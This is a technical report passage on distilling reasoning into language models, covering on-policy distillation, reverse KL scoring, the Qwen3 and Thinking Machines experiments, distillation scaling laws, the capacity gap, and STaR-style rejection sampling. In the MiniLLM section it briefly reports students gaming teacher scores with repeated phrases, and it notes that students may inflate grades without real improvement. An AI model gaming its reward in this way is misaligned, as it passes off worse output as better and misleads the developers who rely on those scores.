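A gain of 23 to 40 points from about a thousand examples is hard to explain unless the base model could already do much of the reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues think pretraining supplies the ability to reason and fine-tuning "just activates it". Ye and colleagues propose much the same, extending LIMA's argument about chatbots. They think a few good demonstrations are enough if the model already has the relevant knowledge and enough room to write out its reasoning.

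The strongest support comes from a test with a different base model. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B on the same 817 examples. It has the same parameter count and design as Qwen2.5-32B, but its pretraining included a smaller amount of good material on mathematics and code. It ended at 10.0% on AIME, so it can't have gained more than 10 points, while Qwen2.5 gained about 40.

Flawed traces also work surprisingly well. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of s1's selected traces correct, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the rest because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. Jiang replaced up to 30% of a teacher's answers with wrong ones, and the student's mathematics score stayed within about 3% of its original level. This suggests that the student was learning to work at length and check itself, since wrong answers should have done more harm if it was learning mathematics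 from the examples.

However, an ability present before distillation may have come from another model. DeepSeek says the pages used to pretrain V3 included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, which could have passed on some of their knowledge indirectly. To rule out exposure to o1's style of reasoning, DeepSeek ran an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before o1. The model's rise to 22.3% suggests that some of the ability was present without that exposure, although the score is far below what the distilled students reached.

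The result with Qwen1.5 may also mean that students with more prior knowledge need fewer examples but still learn new skills from them. With DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, the Llama-3.1-8B student scored only about 5 points below the Qwen2.5-Math-7B student on AIME, even though only the Qwen model was a mathematics specialist. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prior knowledge, because Llama had also trained on a lot of mathematics. Ye and colleagues estimate that Llama 3's pretraining included 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning data.

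A more direct test gives the base model many tries at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the trained model will lead when k is 1 and the base model will catch up as k grows. If the trained model stays ahead, it is solving problems that the base model practically never solves.

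*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) applies this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The paper finds that reinforcement learning did not extend the model beyond what the base model could already solve. DeepSeek's distilled version stayed consistently and significantly above the base model's curve, and the paper concludes that it had learned new reasoning patterns from its teacher.

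This is the best evidence for transfer, but it can't detect an ability that the base model shows very rarely. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 tries on average has only a 2.5% chance of solving it in 256 tries. The distilled model's attempts may also be much longer than the base model's, so giving both models the same number of tries may give the distilled model more compute. The finding about reinforcement learning is also disputed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* cites other work in which longer and more carefully controlled training did expand what a model could solve.

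*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) also finds that distillation extends what the student can do, but gives a different reason. It compares the base model and DeepSeek's student with a third model, trained only on a teacher's answers to questions the base model could already get right. That model received the teacher's way of reasoning without much new knowledge. The paper attributes the wider ability of DeepSeek's student to knowledge that the base model lacked. But questions the base model can already answer are also easier, and models learned less from easier questions in LIMO's experiments, so difficulty could account for some of the difference between the two students.

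Both explanations probably apply, in proportions that depend on the size of the dataset. A few hundred or a thousand traces seem mainly to change how a well-prepared model approaches problems, which fits how little training is needed, the tolerance for errors and the failure on Qwen1.5. The pass@k evidence for transfer comes from a student trained on 800,000 examples, and nobody has shown that 817 examples would do the same. If a developer's base model is already strong in a subject, changing its approach takes a few million tokens of training text, while transferring new capability may take billions.

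## Using the teacher to score the student's own answers

A student that trains on saved teacher text, as DeepSeek's did, always predicts the next token of something the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own text. If it makes a mistake the teacher would never make, it has to carry on from text unlike anything in its training data, which makes further mistakes more likely. Researchers call this exposure bias.

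The problem gets worse with longer answers. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of departing from anything the teacher would write, the student's chance of finishing a 5,000-token reasoning trace without a departure is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares the student to a chess novice who watches a grandmaster's games and seldom sees the positions that novices get into.

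In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) measured the extra error that builds up in this way in a student with 125 million parameters. When the student had trained on the teacher's text, the error kept growing as its answers got longer. When it had trained on its own answers, scored by the teacher, the error stopped growing after about 150 tokens.

Researchers disagree about how much exposure bias matters in practice. DeepSeek's students solved hard problems with long solutions after training only on R1's text. R1's traces include checks and corrections, which probably gave the students some practice at recovering from mistakes.

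### Scoring each token

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the developer runs the teacher over it. At each position, the teacher assigns a probability to each possible next token, given what the student has written so far, but generates no text itself. The developer adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, then has the updated student write new answers. In reinforcement learning, a model's "policy" is its current way of choosing its output, and "on-policy" means that the model trains on that output.

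The usual measure of the difference is the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If qₐ is the student's probability for token a and pₐ is the teacher's, then at each position:

reverse KL = Σ qₐ log(qₐ / pₐ)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. A version that needs less compute uses only the token the student wrote, with log q − log p as the penalty. Over many samples, the average of this penalty approaches the full sum.

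Suppose the question is 4 + 2 × 5, and the student adds before multiplying, so that its working begins "6 × 5". With invented probabilities, the penalties are:

| Token the student wrote | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Penalty (log q − log p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 3.22 |
| × | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.02 |

The average penalty is 1.07, and all of it comes from the "6". The next two tokens are reasonable once the "6" is there, so they add no penalty. Ordinary reinforcement learning would mark the whole answer wrong without locating the mistake. Thinking Machines Lab gives a real example, in which a student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalise the phrases that lead the student to the error, but not the wrong final answer, which follows predictably from them.

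Training on the teacher's text approximately minimises the forward KL divergence, Σ pₐ log(pₐ / qₐ), which penalises different failings from reverse KL. If a teacher uses two methods equally often and a student uses only one of them, the reverse KL is 0.69, but the forward KL is infinite because the student never uses the other method. If the student instead divides its attempts equally among those two methods and a wrong one that the teacher never uses, the forward KL is 0.41 and the reverse KL is infinite. Reverse KL therefore suits a small student that can master one good method but not the teacher's whole range, though the student's answers may become less varied.

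The student can only learn from scores on its own answers, so the teacher can't give a high score to an approach the student never tries. Developers therefore usually fine-tune the student on teacher text first, so that it sometimes produces the kind of answer they want.

### MiniLLM and generalized knowledge distillation

Two groups developed the method for language models in 2023. One of them, Gu and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Microsoft, used the teacher's score as the reward in reinforcement learning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA as its teacher. GPT-4 then rated the student's answers against reference answers on 500 instructions. The student received 76.4% of the reference answers' points, compared with 73.0% without distillation, 73.6% when trained on the teacher's text, and 79.0% for the teacher itself. Using the teacher's score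 thus closed 57% of the gap between the undistilled student and the teacher, while training on the teacher's text closed 10%. These ratings come from a judge model, however, and have the same weaknesses that made the early chatbot results misleading.

Some of their students learned to exploit the scores by writing repeated phrases or short, meaningless strings to which the teacher assigned high probability. After several repetitions of a phrase, a language model tends to assign high probability to another. Gu and colleagues reduced the problem by mixing the teacher's probabilities into the student's sampling and correcting for answer length. Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse KL score "unhackable" because a low score always means that the teacher assigns the text high probability, but the repeated phrases show that such text can still be bad.

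*On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) introduced generalized knowledge distillation, which lets the developer choose how much of the training text the student writes and which divergence to minimise. The teacher had about 3 billion parameters and the students had 77 million to 800 million. On average, the students gained 2.1 times as much as with older distillation methods on summarising, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on grade-school mathematics.

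The method also needed less data. A student that wrote and learned from its own summaries of 5% of the articles beat students trained by older methods on all the articles and their human summaries. The benefit was much smaller on broad tests: 2 percentage points on BIG-Bench Hard and 1 on MMLU.

### Qwen3's comparison with reinforcement learning

Alibaba used on-policy distillation on a much larger scale for its Qwen3 models. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the flagship models went through four stages of training after pretraining, including two of reinforcement learning. Six smaller models, with 0.6 billion to 30 billion parameters, learned from the flagships instead. They first trained on the teachers' answers, then generated their own answers and trained to match the probabilities of a teacher with either 32 billion or 235 billion parameters.

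Alibaba also compared this second phase with reinforcement learning from a similar starting point. The scores are percentages, as Thinking Machines Lab reproduces them.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text only | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

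On-policy distillation scored higher on both tests and took about a tenth of the chip time. The 6.8-point lead on AIME is more reliable than a single-run comparison because Alibaba averaged 64 attempts at each problem, but the test still has only 30 problems. Alibaba also reports that distillation raised pass@64 (the share of problems solved at least once in 64 tries) in preliminary experiments, which is some evidence that it did more than elicit existing abilities.

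The 1,800 GPU-hours exclude the compute used to train the teacher, which had learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning. Alibaba could spread that compute over six students.

### Thinking Machines' replication

Thinking Machines Lab tried to reproduce the result with Qwen3-8B-Base. It first fine-tuned the model on 400,000 reasoning examples from an existing collection, after which the model scored 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. The company also estimated how much more fine-tuning on teacher text it would have taken to reach 70%.

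| Training | AIME 2024 | Teacher FLOP | Student FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 400,000 examples | 60% | 8.5 × 10²⁰ | 3.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Extending this to 2 million examples | about 70% (extrapolated) | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation after the first 400,000 | 70% | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

The company reports savings of 9, 18 and 30 times, each calculated differently. The ninefold saving applies when the 2 million examples already exist. It compares the student's compute for fine-tuning with both models' compute for on-policy distillation. The 18-fold saving is an estimate in GPU-hours, and it is larger because chips score text efficiently. The thirtyfold saving also includes the compute for generating the examples.

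All three savings depend on the extrapolated 70% and leave out the initial fine-tuning. The FLOP figures for 2 million examples are four times those for 400,000, so they seem to cover only the additional 1.6 million. Adding the first stage to both routes reduces the saving from thirtyfold to about 4.4-fold.

The company calculated compute for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 but used the 8-billion-parameter one as the teacher, because it performed slightly better. Scoring therefore took about a quarter of the FLOP in the table. That teacher was one of the six small models Alibaba had already distilled, so the experiment doesn't test transfer directly from a much larger model.

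In another experiment, the company trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps and used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps. Its training also used shorter answers and smaller batches, so the company estimates that it took 50 to 100 times less compute, again excluding the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher. The company reasons that reinforcement learning spends most of its compute searching for strategies that work, and that copying a strategy takes little compute once a model has found it.

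The copy came close to the teacher's AIME score even when it was trained on a single mathematics problem, with 5,120 scored answers. A model can't learn much mathematics from one problem, so most of this gain presumably came from eliciting ability the copy already had.

### Several specialist teachers

By 2026, developers were also using on-policy distillation to combine models. Training one model with reinforcement learning on mathematics, then code, then agent tasks tends to weaken the skills it learned earlier. Developers can instead train a separate specialist model for each subject and have each specialist score the same student's answers in that subject. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, named this method multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

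*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialist teachers with 250 billion parameters each. Only one teacher scores each answer, so teacher compute depends on the number and length of the answers, not the number of teachers. DeepSeek-V4 used more than ten teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) points out that specialists in these projects are usually the same size as the student and come from the same base model. Reinforcement learning had already produced the abilities, and distillation combined them in one model. The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. When Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on company documents mixed with chat data, the model's instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. Using the original Qwen3-8B as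 the teacher raised the score to 83%, and the model kept what it had learned from the documents.

Scoring the student's own answers may not be essential when teacher and student are this similar. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers recovered most of the gain when the specialists had stayed close to the student. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a finding that well-tuned training on saved data matched the multi-teacher method, and that merging the specialists' parameters recovered most of the gains.

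### What scoring costs the teacher

Scoring a token takes the teacher about as much compute as writing one. Thinking Machines Lab's FLOP figures imply that the teacher scored about 1.3 billion tokens. That gives a leverage ratio of at least 35,000 for a teacher pretrained on at least 15 trillion tokens. Reaching 70% with more teacher text would have required about 40 times as much teacher compute.

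Scoring also takes less chip time per FLOP than writing, because the teacher can process all the tokens of a finished answer together.

The teacher generated no text in this phase, so its output token count would be zero even though the student gained 10 points. The number of tokens the teacher processed would be a better measure of its compute. The scores can be compact. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a student that learned from seven specialists using one number for each token the student wrote, and *Micius-Flash* (2026) keeps the teacher's scores for its 32 most likely tokens and a single total for the rest.

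This method can also run on modest hardware. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes a test on a single server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. A 35-billion-parameter student learned from another version of the same model to keep its reasoning shorter without losing performance, though this was a change of habit rather than a new ability.

### When the customer sees only text

A customer of a commercial model usually receives only text, so they can't get these scores. Matching the full probabilities also requires the teacher and student to divide text into tokens in the same way, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out. The version with one number per token needs less information, but the provider would still have to return probabilities for text the customer supplies.

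The customer can instead ask the teacher to grade the student's answers. Each request contains a question, an answer and a rubric that lists criteria, such as whether the method is valid and whether each step is correct. The teacher returns a grade, and reinforcement learning makes the student more likely to produce highly graded answers. The teacher could also rank several answers to the same question. Anthropic has alleged that Chinese developers used Claude as a grader in this way.

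A grade contains much less information than a score for every token. A grade from one to ten has at most 3.3 bits of information, and a ranking of four answers has at most 4.6, even if the answers are thousands of tokens long. Grading each step separately would provide more. The student may also learn to get higher grades without getting better at the task.

Other methods also learn from text alone. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) analyses methods that obtain several teacher answers to each prompt and use them to give feedback on the student's current answers. *SODA* (2026) describes training a separate model to score the teacher's answers above the student's, while the student trains to raise its own score. The teacher then has to supply only ordinary answers, because the separate model grades the student.

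Grading also produces few output tokens. Suppose a teacher grades 100,000 answers of 4,000 tokens each and writes ten tokens per grade. It reads about 400 million tokens and writes 1 million. A teacher with 37 billion active parameters, like R1, would use about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for this, less than a tenth of what DeepSeek needed to write its 800,000 examples once. If the teacher reasons at length before each grade, it uses more compute and writes more tokens.

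Normally only someone who holds the teacher's weights, the file of its parameters, can get the full probabilities. A state distilling models it controls has those weights, so it can use the stronger method without a foreign company's service. Account bans and hidden reasoning traces would not stop it.

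## Scaling laws for distillation and the gap between teacher and student

A developer who has a teacher's weights can also train a student to match the teacher's probabilities on ordinary text during pretraining. The teacher must then process every token the student trains on. Busbridge and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, measured how well this works for many teacher-student pairs and summarised the results in a formula called a distillation scaling law.

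The models had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and trained on a few billion to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The distillation law is based on 697 runs, and a companion law for ordinary pretraining is based on 73. Both predict a model's loss, which is the average of −log p per token on text kept out of training, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual token. A lower loss is better. The predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses.

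### The fitted law

For ordinary pretraining, a model with N parameters and D training tokens reaches a loss of:

L₀ = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, about 1.22 in these experiments. The two fractions shrink as the model and the dataset grow. The loss of a distilled student is:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / d₁L₀)^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A′/N^α′ + B′/D^β′)^γ′

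The first term, L_T, is the teacher's loss. The rest is the student's shortfall, the extra loss from copying the teacher imperfectly. The last bracket makes the shortfall smaller for students with more parameters or more training tokens. The square bracket compares L_T with L₀, the loss the same student would have reached by ordinary pretraining on the same number of tokens. When L_T is close to L₀, the student copies the teacher almost perfectly. As L_T falls further below L₀, the shortfall grows. The constants c₀, c₁, d₁ and f₁ set how fast it grows and where the growth begins.

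The teacher's size and training data don't appear in the formula, because they affected the student only through the teacher's loss, L_T. A small teacher trained on a lot of text is as useful as a large one trained on less, provided their losses are equal.

Busbridge and colleagues distilled a teacher with 1.82 billion parameters into a student with 546 million and measured a student loss of 2.42. Suppose both models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio in the study and roughly the one that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. The scaling law then gives a teacher loss of 2.25 and a student loss 0.17 higher, matching the measured 2.42. Ordinary pretraining on the same 10.9 billion tokens would give a loss of 2.51, and it would need about 25.6 billion tokens, 2.3 times as many, to reach 2.42.

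That student minimised the forward KL divergence. With reverse KL, the usual choice in on-policy distillation, the same pair of models reached only 2.70. Reverse KL is a poor fit for pretraining because it lets the student concentrate on a few plausible continuations of a text, while a pretrained model has to predict all of them.

### When distillation saves compute

Distillation saved only about 10% of the compute, even though the student needed less than half as much text as in ordinary training. By the usual approximations, training the 546-million-parameter student took 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and running the teacher over the same text took another 4.0 × 10¹⁹, for a total of 7.6 × 10¹⁹, compared with 8.4 × 10¹⁹ for the longer ordinary run. These figures exclude the teacher's own pretraining, which took 4.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, nearly five times as much as the ordinary run, so training a teacher for this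 one student alone would waste compute.

Saving the teacher's probabilities would spread the compute used to generate them across several students, but about ten students of this size would have to share them before distillation became more compute-efficient. Storage is also a problem, because a full list of probabilities takes about 129 kilobytes per token, or 1.4 petabytes for 10.9 billion tokens. Keeping only the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens made students worse, but Busbridge and colleagues recovered nearly all of the lost performance by also training students on the real next token.

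Even when the teacher's compute isn't counted, distillation loses its advantage over ordinary pretraining once the student has enough data. Distillation speeds up learning, but it doesn't change what a model of a given size can represent. With unlimited data, ordinary pretraining finds the best model of that size, and distillation matches it only if the teacher has exactly the right loss.

For a student with 198 million parameters and a teacher with 12.6 billion, the fitted law predicts a loss of 2.54 after 4 billion tokens of distillation, compared with 2.79 for ordinary pretraining. The distilled student's lead disappears at roughly 170 billion tokens, and with unlimited data it reaches a loss of 2.43, compared with 2.38 for the ordinary student. For a student with 1 billion parameters and the same teacher, the crossover comes at around 2 trillion tokens. The student training compute at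 the crossover is about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the smaller student and about 10²² for the larger one. The estimate for the larger student is extrapolated well beyond the 512 billion tokens that Busbridge and colleagues tested, and both estimates are imprecise because the curves cross at a shallow angle.

They also used the law to find the best way to divide a compute budget, depending on which parts of the teacher's compute the developer has to supply.

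| Teacher costs included | Best teacher | Where extra compute should go |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any with the right loss for the student | Student training |
| Running an existing teacher | Small, and trained on as much text as possible | Increasingly to running a larger teacher |
| Training a teacher whose stored probabilities serve many students | About 20 tokens per parameter | Increasingly to student training |
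| Training and running a teacher for one student | About 20 tokens per parameter on a small budget, many more on a large one | For students under about 3 billion parameters, to student training and running the teacher in equal parts |

Distillation beats ordinary pretraining only in the first two cases, where the compute budget excludes the teacher's training. Busbridge and colleagues think this should be expected, because otherwise training a teacher first would beat training the student directly on the data for the same total compute.

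They estimate that a 500-million-parameter student can reach a loss of 2.4 with about three-quarters of the compute that ordinary pretraining needs, and that a 10-billion-parameter student can reach 2.2 with about half. They say these figures include the compute used to train the teacher, but that contradicts their own finding that distillation never saves compute when the teacher's training is included. The figures fit the case where the teacher already exists and only the compute to run it is added. Even then, the figures are optimistic, because the calculation allows a small teacher trained on up to 10¹⁷ tokens, far more text than any developer has.

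### Why a stronger teacher can produce a worse student

The law also reproduces the capacity gap, the finding that a student can learn less from a much stronger teacher than from a moderately stronger one. The table applies the fitted coefficients to a student with 198 million parameters and 128 billion training tokens. Each teacher trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's loss | Student's shortfall | Student's loss |
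|---|---|---|---|
| 546 million | 2.515 | 0.026 | 2.541 |
| 1.82 billion | 2.251 | 0.201 | 2.452 |
| 4.82 billion | 2.077 | 0.383 | 2.460 |
| 7.75 billion | 2.004 | 0.464 | 2.468 |
| 12.6 billion | 1.935 | 0.542 | 2.477 |
| No teacher (ordinary pretraining) | | | 2.484 |

From the first teacher to the second, the teacher's loss falls by more than the student's shortfall grows, so the student improves. After that the shortfall grows faster, so the student gets worse. The best teacher in the table has a loss about 9% below what the student would have reached alone. The differences among the last four teachers are no larger than the law's prediction error of about 1%, but Busbridge and colleagues also saw students get worse with stronger teachers in their experiments. A teacher that is too strong does this student little harm, but one that is too weak leaves it worse off than having no teacher.

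Their explanation is that a better teacher devotes some of its capacity to patterns the student can't learn. They prove this for a simple mathematical model in which the teacher and student each combine a fixed set of patterns, with a limit on the total size of the weights. Suppose the right answer gives four patterns a weight of 1 each, and the squares of the teacher's weights can add up to no more than 2. A teacher that can represent only two of the patterns can give both the correct weight, while one that can represent all four has to reduce each weight to 0.71. The second teacher is closer to the right answer overall, but a student that can represent only the first two patterns learns a weight of 0.71 for each from it, instead of the correct weight of 1 it would have learned from the weaker teacher.

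The same thing happened with small neural networks trained on an artificial puzzle that mixed easy and hard cases, where one student improved and then got worse as its teacher grew. Training a large teacher on more data also eventually harmed the student, so the teacher's size isn't the only cause. In the language models, the student's probabilities moved further from the teacher's as the teacher improved.

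Researchers knew of the effect before this law. *Lifting the Curse of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) describes it as "large teacher, poor student" and derives a trade-off in which raising the teacher's capacity first helps the student and then harms it. In *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to turn the effect into a rule for choosing a teacher. They worked with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and made each student by pruning its teacher (deleting the parts that contribute least). The best teacher had about 2.5 times as many parameters as the student, and a straight line fitted the results almost perfectly.

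Zhang and colleagues then made 3-billion-parameter students from two versions of LLaMA-2. The student of the 7-billion-parameter teacher scored 28.5% on MMLU, while the student of the stronger 13-billion-parameter teacher scored 26.8%. Guessing gives 25% on this test, so the comparison is weak evidence. Pruning also complicates the rule, because at a fixed student size, a larger teacher loses more of its parameters and its student starts from a more damaged model. Some of the harm that Zhang and colleagues attribute to the gap between teacher and student may come from this heavier pruning.

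Busbridge and colleagues treat the straight line as a special case that holds when every teacher has trained on the compute-optimal amount of data. Their students were trained from scratch, and in the table above the best teacher has about nine times as many parameters as the student. The factor of 2.5 is therefore not a general limit on the size ratio between teacher and student.

### Long reasoning and small students

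None of these laws directly predicts the result of fine-tuning on a teacher's text. They describe pretraining loss in students trained on the teacher's full probabilities, while the students of DeepSeek-R1 were already pretrained and learned from sampled answers. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to carry over but say they can't be sure. Most of their models scored close to chance on grade-school mathematics and MMLU, so the study couldn't relate loss to reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the capacity gap may matter less for text, because a single chosen token gives the student less to match than a full list of probabilities.

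Experiments on text have found something similar. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025), ten chat models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters were trained on solutions to the 7,500 training problems in MATH. One experiment compared long reasoning traces from QwQ-32B-Preview with short solutions from Qwen2.5-32B. The other compared short solutions from Qwen2.5-72B with short solutions from Qwen2.5-3B. The table shows the difference in the Qwen2.5 students' average scores on five mathematics tests, in percentage points.

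| Student's parameters | Long traces minus short solutions | Large teacher minus small teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| 1.5 billion | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| 3 billion | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| 7 billion | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| 14 billion | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| 32 billion | +13.7 | +6.5 |

The four Llama students followed the same pattern, and the effect again changed from harm to benefit at around 3 billion parameters. Parameter count doesn't fully explain this, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics lost much less from long traces than a general model of the same size. Li and colleagues therefore suspect that small students lack the background knowledge to follow a strong teacher's reasoning.

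Li and colleagues address this by mixing easy and hard examples. With one long trace for every four short solutions, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 45.9%, compared with 40.3% for long traces alone and 43.4% for short solutions alone. Mixing the large and small teachers' solutions in the same proportion gave 45.8%, about 6 points more than either teacher's solutions alone. The 3-billion-parameter Llama student gained less, averaging 35.1% with mixed lengths and 33.1% with short solutions alone. Li and colleagues tried several proportions and used the one with the highest average, which may inflate the scores for mixing.

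*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) reports a rerun of the Qwen experiments that adds the students' scores before distillation. In most cases, distillation made the student worse. The students were chat models already trained extensively in mathematics, and training on a few thousand more solutions seems to have disrupted what they had already learned. Much of the table above therefore compares how much distillation harmed the students. Kajitsuka and colleagues also found that an earlier remedy for the capacity gap had seemed to work mainly because its training settings changed the student less. The remedy was probably the mixing method, since they were working from Li and colleagues' code.

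For a fairer test, they chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which the teachers led the students by more than 30 points on average. They also let each student train on every problem its teacher solved. Li and colleagues had kept only problems that both teachers solved, which isolates the effect of the explanations but removes one of the stronger teacher's advantages.

Distillation now usually helped. On 8 of the 11 tasks where it did, the smallest students learned better from a 14-billion-parameter teacher than from a 72-billion-parameter one, a sign of the capacity gap. With short and long reasoning, the sign appeared on only 2 of 10 tasks. When one teacher was far better at a task than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's at every size. Most of that advantage came from the number of correct examples. On the two tasks where the teachers differed most, the stronger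 one supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many, and its lead largely disappeared when both supplied the same number. Results for individual tasks are uncertain because each had only about 100 test questions and most came from single runs.

A larger test with modern reasoning models suggests that a model's strength is a poor guide to how well it teaches. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 teachers write long reasoning traces for the same 5,000 mathematics problems, then trained five base models on each teacher's traces. They repeated the procedure three times and averaged the results. The table gives scores on four competition-level tests for some of the teacher-student pairs.

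| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B student | Qwen2.5-7B student | Qwen2.5-3B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 91.1 | 77.1 | 47.3 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 40.7 | 22.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 52.0 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 52.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 51.8 | 33.3 |

R1 was one of the strongest teachers, but the 3-billion-parameter student learned more from Qwen3-8B. The 14-billion-parameter student did almost as well with a teacher less than a third of its own size as with R1. GPT-OSS-120B scored higher than QwQ-32B, but its students scored 10 to 11 points lower than QwQ-32B's. This suggests that students can struggle as much with unfamiliar reasoning as with difficult reasoning. Most of the students were Qwen models, which may favour Qwen teachers, although a Llama student also scored far lower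 with GPT-OSS-120B (15.2) than with R1 (28.1).

Yang and colleagues propose a way to predict which traces will suit a student. For every token in a trace, they record its surprisal, which is −log p under the student's probabilities, and its rank among the student's possible next tokens. They divide the average rank by the average surprisal. A low ratio means that the student would be unlikely to generate the trace, but that the trace's tokens still rank among the student's more plausible options. Across the five students, this ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the final scores. Calculating it takes one pass of the student over a small sample of traces, so a developer can compare teachers before generating a full dataset with any of them.

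These results show that more generation compute can improve a small student only up to a limit. Under the pretraining law, the loss of the 198-million-parameter student with the 1.82-billion-parameter teacher falls from 2.60 to 2.45 as its data grows from 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, and would fall only to 2.38 with unlimited data. A stronger teacher doesn't remove that floor. On reasoning tests, the 3-billion-parameter student reached only 34.2% with the best of 11 teachers, although several of the teachers scored above 85%.

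Large students lose less than small ones when they learn from a very strong teacher. The 14-billion-parameter student scored within 0.3 points of its best result when it learned from R1, while the three smaller Qwen students scored 5 to 6 points lower with R1 than with their best teacher. Consistent with this, when DeepSeek fine-tuned a base model of R1's size, the resulting model scored higher on AIME than the checkpoint that had generated the training traces. A rival with a base model close to the teacher's size would probably see little of the capacity gap, but outside researchers have tested for the gap only in students with up to 70 billion parameters.

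## Generated data that takes a model beyond its teacher

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would score the same as the teacher. Copying the best available model therefore helps more developers reach the frontier but doesn't advance it. To build a better model, a developer needs training answers better than the teacher's usual ones. Rejection sampling can supply them by keeping only the answers that pass a check. The check adds information the teacher lacked, for example from an answer key, software tests or a program that verifies proofs.

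### Keeping the teacher's best answers

Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem on 10% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts is correct is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. With 1,000 such problems, one attempt at each solves about 100, while 20 attempts at each solve about 880. If a student trained on these correct solutions then solves 30% of new problems of the same kind on its first attempt, its success rate is three times the teacher's. The student can be a copy of the teacher, so this method doesn't need a stronger model.

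The developer can repeat the cycle with the improved model, but the gains from selection alone soon shrink. Suppose the teacher uses two methods equally often, one that works 20% of the time and one that works 5% of the time. Its overall success rate is 12.5%, and 80% of its correct answers use the better method. A student that learns to use the methods in that proportion solves 17% of problems. Another round raises the rate to 19%, but selection alone can never raise it above 20%. To go further, the model has to improve at the better method or find new methods that training can then reinforce.

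### STaR and expert iteration

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) ran this loop on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. In each round, the model wrote out its reasoning and an answer to every question. The researchers fine-tuned the original GPT-J on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then used the fine-tuned model to generate the next round's data.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% when the prompt included worked examples. Training it on the correct answers without reasoning gave 60.0%. STaR reached 72.5%, close to the 73.0% scored by a GPT-3 model that was thirty times larger and trained only on answers.

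The loop stalls when the model can't solve any new training problems, because failed attempts add nothing to its training data. To get around this, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training. Without hints, the model scored 68.8% on CommonsenseQA. In an addition experiment with hints, it also solved many nine- and ten-digit problems, which were longer than any in its training data.

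The starting model still mattered a great deal. GPT-2 was too weak to begin the loop even on addition, and GPT-J's score on grade-school mathematics rose only from 3.1% to 10.1% after 36 rounds.

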